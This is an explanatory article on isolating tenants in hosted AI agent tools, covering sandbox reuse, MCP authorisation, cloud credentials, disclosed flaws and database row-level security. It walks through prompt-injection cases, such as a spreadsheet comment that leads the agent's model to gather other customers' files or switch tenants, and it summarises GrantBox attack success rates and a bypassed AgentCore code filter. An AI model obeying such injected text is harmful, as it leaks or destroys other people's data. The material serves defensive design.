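Starting a pod from scratch can take several seconds, so agent platforms often keep a warm pool of sandboxes already started. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* says the platform can assign one in milliseconds. TechInformed's *Google launches Agent Sandbox for secure AI agents on Kubernetes* (2025) reports that Google's hosted version starts sandboxes in under a second, up to 90 per cent faster than a cold start.

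Nothing from earlier customers remains in a warm pool if the platform destroys each sandbox after one tenant has used it. Cleaning a used sandbox and returning it to the pool is much harder to get right. The platform has to remove files, background processes, installed packages and saved logins, and a malicious tenant may have hidden a program where the cleaning doesn't reach. The retailer's spreadsheet could then end up in the same sandbox as that program.

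Unused sandboxes also carry some risk. The platform starts them before it knows which tenant will need them, so any credentials already inside go to whoever claims the sandbox. It should add a tenant's credentials only after that tenant claims the sandbox. Sandboxes already in the pool when the operator releases a security fix lack the fix, so the operator has to replace those too.

### Snapshots

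A snapshot saves a running sandbox's memory and files so the platform can restore the sandbox later. TechInformed reports that Google's Pod Snapshots reduce start times from minutes to seconds.

A sandbox's memory may contain passwords and keys that no program ever wrote to disk. If an operator takes a snapshot after a program has loaded a key, then starts 50 sandboxes from that snapshot, all 50 contain the key. Deleting the sandboxes doesn't delete the copy in the snapshot. If several tenants will use a snapshot, the operator should therefore take it before customer data or credentials enter the sandbox.

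Copied random-number state is harder to notice. Software commonly generates random numbers by repeatedly transforming a hidden value, the state. Two sandboxes from the same snapshot begin with the same state, and if both generate their first login token from it, the tokens will be identical. Independent 128-bit tokens would match with a probability of only 2⁻¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10⁻³⁹). A tenant could then learn another tenant's token by looking at its own.

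The remedy is to add fresh randomness after each restore. In a microVM, the host can signal the guest kernel to do this, but a program with its own random-number generator may continue from the old state. Python's random module has this problem because it normally seeds itself only when first loaded. Python's secrets module requests new values from the operating system each time, so it is the right choice for tokens.

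### Quotas

One tenant can also harm others by using up shared resources. Kubernetes quotas cap the processor time, memory and number of pods in a namespace, but Stakater points out that these caps aren't enough if tenants can create namespaces. A tenant with a limit of 10 processors per namespace could create 20 namespaces and claim 200 processors, so the operator needs to limit each tenant's total use.

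Ordinary quotas may not protect a warm pool. Suppose a platform keeps 100 sandboxes ready and can prepare five more per second, just enough for normal demand. If one tenant's agent requests an extra 25 per second, the pool is empty after four seconds and every tenant must wait for a cold start. A program that endlessly retries a failed tool call could cause this without malicious intent. Limiting how quickly each tenant can claim sandboxes would prevent this and also protect the API server and scheduler from excessive requests.

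### Registries, build systems and the 2024 Wiz studies

Tenants often share an image registry. An attacker who can replace an image there can put code into every sandbox that later starts from that image, without needing to escape a sandbox. Build systems, which turn customers' source code into images, are also attractive targets because they run instructions that customers supply, often on machines that hold credentials for the registry.

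Wiz showed how such weaknesses could expose customers of three AI services in 2024:

- At Hugging Face, Wiz uploaded a model that ran code when the service loaded it, and gained wider access to the shared Kubernetes cluster. A separate flaw in the build system gave access to a shared registry. Hugging Face fixed both problems and began scanning its cloud configuration continuously.
- At Replicate, which runs AI models for customers, a malicious model could reach a shared queue and interfere with other customers' requests and results. Replicate fixed the flaw, then encrypted its internal traffic and restricted containers' network privileges.
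- At SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, an ordinary training job could reach internal services that didn't require a login. Wiz became a cluster administrator and could access other customers' secrets and files. SAP had fixed the flaws by May 2024.

There is no public count of exposed customers for any of the three, and no known misuse of these flaws. The companies have since closed these particular attack routes, so the studies are better evidence of recurring design mistakes than of the services' current security.

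### Smithery's build server

A similar mistake exposed many agent tools in 2025. Smithery hosts MCP servers that other developers write. They submit source code, and Smithery builds an image from it and runs the server.

GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP Server Hosting* explains that Smithery's build system didn't properly check one of the settings in a submitted project, so a malicious project could obtain files from elsewhere on the build machine. One file contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran Smithery's servers.

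The build system needed the token to store images, but the token also let its holder run commands on Smithery's machines. The token covered 3,243 applications, including most of the hosted MCP servers and parts of Smithery's own infrastructure. Fly.io runs applications in virtual machines, but the virtual machines offered no protection because Fly.io's control plane accepted the token as genuine.

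GitGuardian used the token to record traffic to one server and found a client's API key in it. GitGuardian says thousands of customers' keys could have leaked in the same way, but the number of applications doesn't show how many customers used them. GitGuardian found no evidence that an attacker had exploited the flaw. It reported the flaw on 13 June 2025, and Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the fix on 15 June.

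If the token had only allowed storing images, an attacker could not have used it to control the machines directly, but might still have replaced other developers' images. Each build therefore needs a token that works only for its own project.

### IngressNightmare

An ingress controller receives traffic from outside a cluster and passes it to the right workload. In March 2025, Wiz disclosed a group of flaws called IngressNightmare in ingress-nginx, a controller that the Kubernetes project maintained. Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025) says more than 40 per cent of clusters used ingress-nginx.

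The most serious flaw in ingress-nginx, rated 9.8 out of 10, was in the component that checks new routing rules. Only the API server should normally contact this component, but it accepted requests from anything on the pod network without a login, and an attacker could make it run code. By default, ingress-nginx could also read all the cluster's Secrets, the Kubernetes records that hold passwords and keys, so the attacker could often take over the whole cluster.

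A code interpreter's sandbox may be on the pod network. If so, a malicious tenant in a cluster without suitable network policies could have attacked the controller without escaping from the sandbox. gVisor or a microVM would not have stopped the attack, which needed only a network connection.

Published figures give different impressions of how many systems were exposed. Wiz's *IngressNightmare* estimated that 43 per cent of cloud environments were vulnerable and found over 6,500 clusters that exposed the component directly to the internet. VulnCheck (2025), which sells vulnerability data, concluded that few vulnerable systems were reachable from the internet. Neither internet count measures the danger to a shared agent platform, where the attacker may already have a pod in the cluster. Nobody has published the number of tenants exposed.

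Cloud Native Now's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerabilities Surface in Ingress Nginx* quotes a researcher at the security company Sysdig who knew of no attacks at the time of disclosure. The fix took almost three months. Wiz found ways around three proposed patches before the maintainers released versions 1.12.1 and 1.11.5, which removed the dangerous check. Wiz also recommended network policies that let only the API server connect to the component.

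Those who installed the update may not get future security patches. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026) announced that the project would retire the controller in March 2026 and stop releasing security patches. Rancher, which makes software for managing clusters, restricts later patched images to commercial customers, according to its *Guide to Ingress NGINX Retirement*. Microsoft's *Update on the Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Application Routing add-on and Ingress-NGINX* (2025) promised critical patches for its managed version only through November 2026.

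On 18 November 2026, CERT-EU's *Critical vulnerabilities in Nginx* (2026) reported five flaws in NGINX, the web server that ingress-nginx uses. Each could let an attacker run code without logging in, but only with certain settings. Researchers had demonstrated an attack on one, but CERT-EU knew of no real attacks. In *Kritiske Nginx-hull kan slippe hackere inn i Kubernetes* (Jørgenrud, 2026), Martin Ehrnst of the company Evidi is concerned that many Kubernetes users have put off moving to a replacement and now have vulnerable software with no fix.

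### From Copilot's sandbox to an Azure node

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a user's mail, files and calendar, and it runs Python for tasks such as drawing charts. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes how researcher Ori Lahav got from Copilot's Python sandbox to the Kubernetes node underneath. The sandbox had no internet access, and Lahav could not reach other Copilot sessions from it. But the sandbox was based on a product that any Azure customer can rent, so Lahav could study the same environment directly.

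Incorrect file permissions let code gain administrator rights inside the sandbox. Lahav got out of the sandbox and took control of the node by exploiting one of the node's services, which helps containers start before their images have finished downloading. The service ran with administrator rights, accepted requests from the sandbox without a login and didn't properly check their contents.

Azure had not placed any other tenant's workloads on that node, so an attack would have exposed one customer at a time. But the node had internet access, which let an attacker bypass the sandbox's network restrictions. If a user gave Copilot a document with hidden instructions, the attacker could send out the user's data and ask Copilot further questions, using the user's access to mail and files. Lahav's video simulated the internet connection to the attacker because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

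Villamil (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, reports that about 20 million people use Copilot, but Rubrik did not show that one attack could reach all of them. Joe Hladik, who leads Rubrik Zero Labs, said the attack could reach hundreds or thousands of files, or many more, within a victim's organisation.

Microsoft fixed the sandbox permissions on 19 March 2026 and the flaw on the node in mid-April. Lahav received a $48,000 bounty. In June, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) listed no known exploitation. The vulnerable service also ran on nodes in AKS, Microsoft's managed version of Kubernetes, where customers had to update their node images to install the fix.

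The service on the node, the ingress-nginx component and SAP's internal services all trusted requests because of where they came from. That is unsafe on an agent platform, where code inside the network may belong to an attacker. According to *Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, notes on a conference talk, Lahav recommends limiting pods' access to the host's network and securing internal services as carefully as public ones.

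## Whose permissions does a hosted tool use?

A hosted tool can act with permissions from its user, its operator, or both. An attacker who influences the tool can misuse either kind without escaping the sandbox. If the retailer's code interpreter holds a password for the order database, a script can delete the orders even though the microVM, processor and orchestrator all work as designed.

### Six identities in one call

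Suppose the sales manager asks the agent to compare the spreadsheet with recent orders, which the retailer keeps in a hosted sales system. The agent calls an MCP server that can search that system. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the trust relationships behind such a call can span several systems and organisations.

| Participant | In the retailer's call | What it typically presents |
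|---|---|---|
| User | The sales manager | A login |
| Agent | The program that runs the model's loop | The agent service's own credentials |
| MCP client | The part of the agent that connects to the tool server | An access token that the manager approved |
| Tool server | The MCP server for the sales system | A token or key for the sales system |
| Cloud workload | The virtual machine or sandbox that runs the tool's code | Temporary credentials for a cloud role |
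| Downstream service | The sales system | Nothing, because it checks what the tool server presents |

The sales system can check only the last credential in this chain. If the tool server presents a token that the manager approved, the sales system can apply the manager's own permissions and log the manager's name. If the server presents its own credential, the sales system can't distinguish a request that began with the manager from one that began with another customer or with a comment in a spreadsheet. The tool server then has to separate these requests itself.

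### Cloud roles and the metadata service

A cloud role is a named set of permissions, such as permission to read one storage folder. An administrator attaches the role to a program, and the cloud provider issues temporary credentials whenever the program needs them. If stolen, these credentials stop working when they expire, whereas a permanent key works until someone revokes it.

The program usually gets these credentials from an instance metadata service at a fixed internal address. Only software on the same machine can reach that address, so the service doesn't require a password.

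A tool that opens any web address it receives, such as a page reader, can expose its host's credentials. An attacker can give it the internal address that supplies those credentials instead of a website's address. The tool makes the request from inside the machine, receives the credentials and may return them as if they were the contents of a web page. Security engineers call this attack server-side request forgery (SSRF).

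Newer metadata services require the program to obtain a session token first, using a different type of request. An attacker who can choose only the address usually can't make that request. But code running inside the machine can send both requests, so the extra step does little to stop it.

An agent service can have the same weakness before it calls any tool. To find out where to log in, an MCP client fetches addresses that the tool server supplies, and a malicious server can supply internal ones. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends blocking internal address ranges, checking every redirect and sending these requests through a filtering proxy. Checking a domain name once isn't enough, because an attacker can point the name to a safe address during the check and an internal one afterwards.

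In March 2026, Microsoft disclosed a related flaw, CVE-2026-26118, in its Azure MCP tools. One tool took an Azure resource identifier as input, but an attacker could supply a web address instead. According to Microsoft, quoted in SecurityWeek, the server would then send a request to that address and might include its own identity token. An attacker who captured the token had the same access as the server. Cisco Talos (2026) notes that this didn't include wider administrator rights, so the damage depended on how much access the operator had given the server.

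### What MCP requires of access tokens

The current authorisation rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026. They build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. In OAuth's terms, the MCP client is the program requesting access and the tool server is the resource. An authorisation server, which another organisation may run, logs the user in and issues access tokens.

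When the retailer's agent first contacts the MCP server for the sales system, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The tool server refuses the request and tells the client where to find the authorisation server. It should also list the permissions, called scopes, that the request needs.
2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the manager's browser, where the manager logs in and approves the scopes.
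3. The authorisation server sends the client a one-time code through the browser.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every request it sends to the tool server.

An attacker might intercept the one-time code. To make a stolen code useless, the client creates a secret before the login and sends only a hash of it, which doesn't reveal the secret. The client must later send the secret itself to exchange the code.

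Each token should work at only one tool server. The client must name that server when it requests approval and when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. If the manager also connects a malicious weather tool, the tool's operator can't use the weather token to read the retailer's orders. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a token can be bound to one server only if the authorisation server supports it.

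The rules also forbid a tool server from passing the client's token on to another service. If the server needs data from a separate sales system, it must get a separate token from that system's authorisation server. Otherwise, one stolen token could open several services, and the sales system's logs might attribute requests to the wrong program. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol applies a similar principle to clients, explicitly forbidding them from reusing credentials from one authorisation server at another.

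A client should request only the scopes it needs and ask for more when a task requires them. The retailer's agent could start with permission to read orders, and the manager would have to approve another scope before the agent could change them.

These rules leave gaps. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server can comply with the protocol without requiring a login. Anyone who steals a token can still use it at the intended server until it expires, which is why MCP recommends short-lived tokens. A server can also check every token correctly but still use a cloud role that can read every customer's files.

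Many servers don't meet the basic requirements. The security vendor veridicuscan.app cites a study, *Give Them an Inch and They Take a Mile*, that found insecure authorisation behaviour in 46.4 per cent of 6,137 MCP servers. That category can include minor faults, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many servers an attacker could break into.

### Confused deputies

MCP's rules address one kind of confused deputy in particular, a proxy server that connects many MCP clients to an outside service. The proxy uses a single fixed name with that service. Once the sales manager has approved that name, the service may skip the approval page next time. If an attacker registers their own client with the proxy and persuades the manager to open a link, the earlier approval can cover the attacker's client too, giving the attacker access to the manager's account.

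To prevent this, the proxy must get the manager's consent for each client separately before contacting the outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires the consent page to name the client, list the permissions and show where the authorisation server will send the result. MCP has deprecated the form of automatic registration that makes the attack possible, but proxies that still support it remain at risk.

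A similar problem arises when a tool needs access to its customers' cloud accounts. Suppose the retailer and a wholesaler both use a hosted reporting tool, and each creates a role in its AWS account for the tool to use. If the wholesaler enters the name of the retailer's role in its own settings, the tool may fetch the retailer's data for the wholesaler. The role accepts the request because it comes from the reporting tool.

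Datadog Security Labs recommends that the tool's operator generate a unique external ID for each customer. The retailer sets its role to accept only requests that carry the retailer's ID. When the tool works for the wholesaler, it sends the wholesaler's ID, so AWS refuses access to the retailer's role. The operator must choose the IDs, because a customer who could choose its own might copy the retailer's.

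### Two tenants and one prompt injection

Now suppose the reporting tool stores its customers' spreadsheets itself. It keeps them in one bucket on Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, with separate folders for the retailer and the wholesaler. The model writes Python scripts to analyse the files, and the tool runs each script in a new microVM.

In the shared-role design, every sandbox runs under the same role, which can read the whole bucket. The tool's code checks which customer made the request and opens that customer's folder. This is easy to build, and it works as long as nothing else in the sandbox uses the role.

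The other design follows AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation*, in which an MCP server uses the tenant's identity to obtain credentials that work only for that tenant's resources. Ward, Davis and Periyathambi, in *Implement SaaS tenant isolation for Amazon S3*, give a worked example of how to issue them. Applied to the reporting tool, it works like this:

1. The server checks the signature on the caller's token and reads the tenant's name from it.
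2. A separate function writes a policy that allows access only to that tenant's folder.
3. The function asks AWS for temporary credentials for the storage role, with this policy attached.
4. AWS issues credentials that allow only what both the role and the policy permit.
5. The server gives these credentials to the sandbox, whose own role has no access to the bucket.

The retailer's spreadsheet now contains a comment with an instruction to add every other file in the bucket to the agent's report. The model follows this instruction by writing a script. The data the script can read depends on which part of the tool the attacker controls.

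| What the attacker controls | Shared role | Tenant-limited credentials |
|---|---|---|
| A file name, which the server checks correctly | The retailer's folder | The retailer's folder |
| A file name, which the server fails to check | Both folders | The retailer's folder |
| A script running in the sandbox | Both folders | The retailer's folder |
| The function that issues credentials | Not applicable | Both folders |

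With the shared role, the wholesaler could read the retailer's folder without a prompt injection, by asking its own agent to run a script. If the tool had 500 customers, one script could reach all 500 folders, whereas a script with tenant-limited credentials could reach only one.

The function that issues the credentials remains a valuable target. In Ward and colleagues' example, it can take on a role with permission to read, write and delete files throughout the bucket. It should therefore be small and run no customer code.

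The design also fails if the tenant's name comes from an unreliable source. For simplicity, the sample program takes the name from the request, so a caller who changes the name gets credentials for a different folder. Ward and colleagues explain that such functions typically use the contents of a signed token, and they warn against using the sample in production without further security testing. AWS also supports tagging the temporary credentials with the tenant's name. According to AWS, access rules can then compare the tenant with the resource, which avoids writing a new policy for every request.

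Separate folders suit this method well. Tenants who share a database table usually need a filter on each record as well.

Even credentials limited to one tenant expose the retailer's entire folder to the injected script. If the credentials also allow writing and deleting, as they do in the sample, the script could destroy the files. An operator can reduce this risk by issuing read-only credentials for a single file when the task needs no more.

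### Credentials in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Researchers found that AgentCore's sandboxes gave code more permissions than some customers probably expected. A customer can give a code interpreter its own AWS role, for example to read files from S3. The interpreter still had that role's credentials in sandbox mode, which AWS described at the time as having no external network access.

Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that code in such a sandbox could obtain the credentials from the microVM's metadata service. AWS tried to block these requests by rejecting code that contained certain text, but the researchers easily got around the filter. The credentials also worked outside the sandbox, so someone who copied them elsewhere could use permissions for AWS services that the sandbox itself couldn't reach.

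This also let employees exceed their permissions. An employee with few permissions could run code in an interpreter whose role had more, and use that role. AWS's audit log didn't record calls to interpreters by default, and it attributed anything done with the stolen credentials to the interpreter.

AWS told Sonrai that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting the role. It then warned customers in *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that this exposure exists in every network mode. AWS recommends giving the role no more permissions than the people who can use the tool have.

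Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported a related weakness to AWS in November 2025. The metadata service accepted requests without a session token. Unit 42 considered this a minor issue in the code interpreter, where users can run any code anyway. The weakness was more serious in AgentCore Runtime, which hosts the agent's own program, because an SSRF flaw in that program could have given an outsider the agent's credentials.

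On 14 February 2026, AWS made session tokens mandatory for newly deployed agents and let customers require them on older ones. For accounts that already used AgentCore, the browser and code interpreter tools accepted requests with or without a token by default.

The AgentCore starter toolkit is a command-line program that creates an agent and its role automatically. Unit 42 also found that the default role's permissions covered the whole AWS account, so one compromised agent could download other agents' software images, run other agents and use any code interpreter. It could also read or alter other agents' memories if it knew their identifiers, and the researchers found those identifiers in a downloaded image.

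The default role's permissions didn't extend to other AWS accounts, but a software company that ran the retailer's and the wholesaler's agents in one account could have exposed each to the other. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, the role's permissions could also extend beyond AgentCore, to include full access to stored secrets and to DynamoDB, an AWS database service, and read access to every S3 bucket in the account.

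AWS said that roles created this way "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. It has since released a newer command-line tool, and AWS's *Runtime Permissions* directs toolkit users to it.

AWS's first response is reasonable, because a program that reads files from S3 needs some credential, and temporary ones are better than a permanent key. But its argument is weaker for the starter toolkit, where AWS's own software chose the permissions. A customer who accepts the default may never check what the role allows, so a narrow default would protect more people than a warning.

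AWS now advises customers to check each agent's logs for the permissions it has used, and to base its permissions on those. It also recommends permission boundaries, which set a maximum that later policy changes can't exceed, and organisation-wide rules that block actions no agent should ever perform.

Unit 42 found the same problem outside AWS. It deployed a test agent on Google's Vertex AI, and the agent's code obtained the credentials of a Google-managed service identity from the metadata service.

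### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Credential injection keeps secrets out of the sandbox where code written by the model runs, so a script that searches every file and setting there won't find a key. The sandbox sends a request without the secret, or with a meaningless placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination, adds the real credential and forwards the request.

The proxy has to tie each credential to a fixed destination. Without that restriction, the MCP server in the Azure flaw attached its own token to a request for an address the attacker had chosen. The proxy should also remove credentials from replies, since some services return parts of the request in their error messages.

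AWS offers a partial version of this separation. According to AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity*, AgentCore stores long-term secrets separately from agents. Agents never directly receive those secrets or refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens. A short-lived access token can still reach the agent. AWS describes an option that checks the user's full access token and then forwards it to the agent's code, so the code can identify the user. This helps the agent apply each user's permissions correctly, but a flaw in its code could expose the token.

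Credential injection doesn't stop a script from misusing the connection. If the proxy adds a database password to every query, an attacker's script can delete records without learning the password. The attacker loses access when the sandbox closes, which is an improvement over a stolen password, but the script may need only seconds to delete the records.

The proxy can restrict the agent further if it can interpret the requests. Sonrai Security suggests replacing general AWS access with small functions that each perform one predefined operation, which the agent calls through a gateway. The retailer could provide a function that returns a customer's last order date. A hijacked agent could call it for every customer, but couldn't use it to delete an order. Someone has to write a function for each operation, so this approach suits predictable work better than open-ended analysis.

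### Permission manifests

Bühler and colleagues' AgentBound system limits each MCP server to the resources it declares in a manifest, a file that lists capabilities such as reading files or making network connections. The vocabulary of 18 capabilities draws on Android's permission system.

Before a server starts, the user or developer turns these general capabilities into specific permissions, such as read access to one folder or connections to one website. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks everything else. AgentBound doesn't require changes to the server's code.

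In one example, a server for Google Maps contains hidden code that sends requests to an attacker's address instead of Google's. AgentBound would block these requests if the manifest allowed connections only to Google's address.

Bühler and colleagues used AI models to write manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers and sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. The developers who replied said the vocabulary covered every capability their servers needed and judged 80.9 per cent of the manifests correct without changes, though they may differ from those who didn't reply. Errors in a manifest matter because a missing permission would break the server and an unnecessary one would let an attacker do more.

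AgentBound blocked most of the threats in tests with malicious servers and added a negligible delay, 0.6 milliseconds on average.

The researchers designed AgentBound mainly for servers on the user's own computer. For a hosted tool, the retailer would have to trust the provider to enforce the manifest. The capabilities are also too broad to separate tenants or records. A manifest can allow a connection to the order database, but the database's own rules determine which orders the server can change. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't prevent attacks that stay within the permissions a user has granted.

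### Approval for high-impact actions

A tool can require a person's approval before an action that could be harmful or hard to reverse, such as deleting records, issuing a refund or sending files outside the company. The gateway or tool server should enforce this requirement, because a hijacked model could skip a confirmation step that it runs itself.

AgentBound uses consent dialogs for permissions. A server's developer can define fixed permissions in advance, but the user has to approve variable ones, such as access to a new folder, each time the server runs. The user approves the server's access to a resource rather than each action it takes there. If the sales manager lets a server write to a folder, no further dialog appears before it overwrites a file.

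Approval is useful only if the person can see what will happen. When an application installs a local server, MCP's security guidance requires it to show the user the exact command in full. The same rule makes sense for hosted tools. The manager should see the actual recipients, amounts and number of records, because a summary written by the model could leave out the part an attacker added.

Frequent approval requests also make approval less effective, because a manager who sees 50 dialogs a day will probably stop reading them. Limiting approval to high-impact actions reduces the number of requests, but harmful actions that look routine will pass without review.

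### Misuse of access that was properly granted

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, measured how often agents misuse permissions they are supposed to have. Their test system, GrantBox, connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email and files. The researchers generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious instructions, each with a plausible excuse for the harmful action.

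The tests covered GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3. Each model faced 500 attacks in each of two modes. In one mode, the agent chose its next tool after seeing the result of the last one. In the other, it wrote a complete plan before starting.

The attacks succeeded in 90.55 per cent of cases when agents chose tools step by step and in 79.05 per cent when they planned first. Planning reduced the attacks' success rate against GPT-5 from 90.2 to 71.2 per cent but slightly raised it against DeepSeek-V3, from 85.8 to 87.8 per cent. A plan lets the agent compare a new instruction with what it intended to do, but the agent still has permission to follow that instruction.

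These rates come from carefully written attacks on agents without added defences, so they don't predict how often attacks succeed against commercial products. The models are from the GPT-5 generation, and newer ones may resist better. Even so, a much lower rate would be a serious problem for an agent that regularly reads text from strangers. If an attack worked only 1 per cent of the time, an attacker who submitted 100 independent comments through the retailer's web form would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

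When the models planned first, they often asked for confirmation before actions that could cause irreversible damage. But attacks that tampered with a user's workspace, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks, had the highest success rate in most tests. A system of approvals for high-impact operations would probably also let these actions through.

Tenant-limited credentials would have kept the damage from these attacks within one customer's data. To protect that customer from its own agent, the operator has to limit the agent's permissions to what the task needs. Answering the sales manager's question about lapsed customers requires read access to one spreadsheet and the order history. If the agent has only that access, and only for the length of the task, an injected comment can't make it delete an order or change a customer's record, though it might still make the agent disclose what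 it can read.

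## How does one customer's data reach another customer's agent?

A hosted tool can give one customer's data to another customer's agent even if no sandbox fails, because the tool's code controls which records each request can access. In 2025, a bug in one company's MCP server may have exposed the data of about 1,000 customers this way. The best defence is to take the customer's identity from a verified login and have the database limit each request to that customer's records, so that a misled model can't change whose records it gets.

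### Separate, shared and mixed resources

Suppose a hosted sales system stores orders for 500 companies, including the retailer and the wholesaler. The provider could give each company its own database. A query that doesn't specify the company would then return only orders from the database it was sent to.

The provider could instead keep all orders in one table, with a column that names the tenant. Every query then needs a filter on that column, and a query without the filter can return orders from all 500 companies.

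Many designs combine shared and separate infrastructure. The largest customers may pay for their own databases while the rest share one, or a shared tool server may connect to a separate database for each tenant.

The table compares the costs using illustrative prices of $30 a month for a small separate database and $1,500 for a large shared one.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost | Companies whose orders one unfiltered query can return |
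|---|---|---|
| 500 separate databases | $15,000 | 1 |
| One shared database | $1,500 | 500 |
| 20 separate databases and one shared | $2,100 | 480 in the shared database, 1 in each of the others |

Separate databases also take more work to maintain. Each change to the table's structure has to reach all 500, and a database that misses an update may keep an old flaw.

Giving each customer a separate database offers less protection if one shared tool server holds a password that opens them all. A bug in the code that chooses the database could then send one company's request to another company's data. Each request would expose only one company, but an attacker who could control the choice might reach every company's data in turn. Separate databases therefore protect customers best when each has its own credentials.

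### The Asana incident

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server that let assistants such as ChatGPT search and update a customer's projects. A bug in the server may have let users see information from other organisations' projects, teams and tasks. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's email to customers, reports that the bug appears to have been there from the start.

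According to a commentator in SANS's security newsletter *NewsBites*, the server's incomplete access control let users see other customers' data, but only the types of data their own permissions allowed. Public accounts don't explain which check failed, though Asana promised a full post-mortem to customers who asked for one.

Asana found the bug on 4 June, 34 days after the release. Asana's email said it took the server offline at once and then corrected the code. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status updates, shows that Asana announced "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. Asana notified the affected customers the same day. The server returned on 17 June, and Asana reset every connection so that customers could decide when to reconnect.

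UpGuard praises Asana's transparency. Asana deserves credit for the quick shutdown, but for 11 days its status updates gave customers no reason to check their records for other companies' data.

Asana said roughly 1,000 customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. That is less than 1 per cent of its more than 130,000 paying customers, largely because the server was optional. Asana notified every customer with a user who had tried the server, so the figure probably counts companies at risk rather than companies whose data someone saw.

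Asana said that no attack had caused the exposure and that there was no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. It offered customers logs and asked them to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. Even with logs, the full effect would be hard to establish, because an agent could have included another company's task in a summary without its user noticing. That summary might remain in an AI service Asana doesn't control.

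Asana has since released a second version of the server. According to Asana's documentation, administrators can allow or block each AI client separately on this version, whereas blocking the beta version blocks every client. The separate controls limit which clients can connect, but they wouldn't correct a faulty tenant check.

### Reports from 2026

In September 2026, the security company Check Point described a way for one ChatGPT account to reach another without escaping its container. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) explains that the containers of different accounts shared an internal service for software packages, which unintentionally let them communicate. An attacker could use this channel to run hidden tasks in a victim's session with the victim's connected tools.

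In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session within a single turn, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. OpenAI has closed this route, but Check Point warned that other platforms may have the same design. A package service should let sandboxes download packages but not leave data where another tenant's sandbox can read it.

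The evidence for a flaw in Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, is much weaker. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) relays a Reddit post whose author claims to have reached other tenants' sessions and run code in them. OffSeq's analysis is machine-generated and adds no independent evidence. In September, OffSeq listed no confirmed fix.

In Bugcrowd's *URGENT*, a researcher reports that ChatGPT returned another user's session and file data, including health information, during ordinary use. The researcher says the vendor confirmed that the data was real. If so, the case resembles Asana's more than Check Point's, because the data was exposed without an attack.

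Security taxonomies list this kind of failure but don't measure how common it is. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) includes "Improper Multitenancy & Isolation Failure" among 38 threats to MCP systems and groups it with access-control problems. Microsoft's *MCP10* classifies it as over-sharing of context, the material an MCP server keeps while it works. Its hypothetical example is a server that attaches one company's sales data to another company's session.

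### One lookup, built two ways

Suppose the sales manager asks the agent when Hill Street Café last placed an order. The café buys from both the retailer and the wholesaler, and the sales system keeps both companies' orders in one table.

| Order | Tenant | Customer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | retailer | Hill Street Café | 3 March |
| 2077 | wholesaler | Hill Street Café | 19 May |

In a risky design, the model supplies both of the tool's arguments, the tenant and the customer. The model normally enters "retailer" as the tenant and gets the March order. But a comment in the manager's spreadsheet could say that the café's account has moved to the tenant "wholesaler". If the model then enters "wholesaler", the tool returns the May order, which belongs to another company.

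The database answered the query correctly. Checking that the tenant exists wouldn't help, because "wholesaler" is a real tenant. The model could make the same mistake without an attacker, for example by copying an identifier from the wrong document. An instruction to always use "retailer" might make errors rarer, but the model would still choose whose data to read.

In a safer design, the model supplies only the customer's name, and the server works out the tenant:

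1. The server verifies the access token that came with the request and reads the tenant from it.
2. It opens a database transaction, a group of operations that the database treats as one unit, and sets the tenant for that transaction only.
3. It runs a fixed query with the customer's name as the search term.
4. The database checks each row's tenant before returning it.

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, calls the last step row-level security. An administrator could set it up like this:

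```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE orders FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY tenant_rows ON orders
  USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant_id'));
```

The policy hides every row that doesn't belong to the tenant the server set. The spreadsheet comment can still mislead the model, but the model has no argument for changing the tenant, so the worst it can do with this tool is look up the wrong customer of the retailer. The policy also protects against programmers' mistakes. If someone writes a query without the tenant filter, the database still returns only the retailer's rows. If the server forgets to set a tenant, the query fails or returns nothing.

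PostgreSQL never applies these policies to its superusers, and it exempts a table's owner unless the administrator adds the second line above. The tool server therefore needs an ordinary database account. The protection can also fail when servers reuse database connections, because a tenant setting that outlasts its transaction could apply to the next customer's request.

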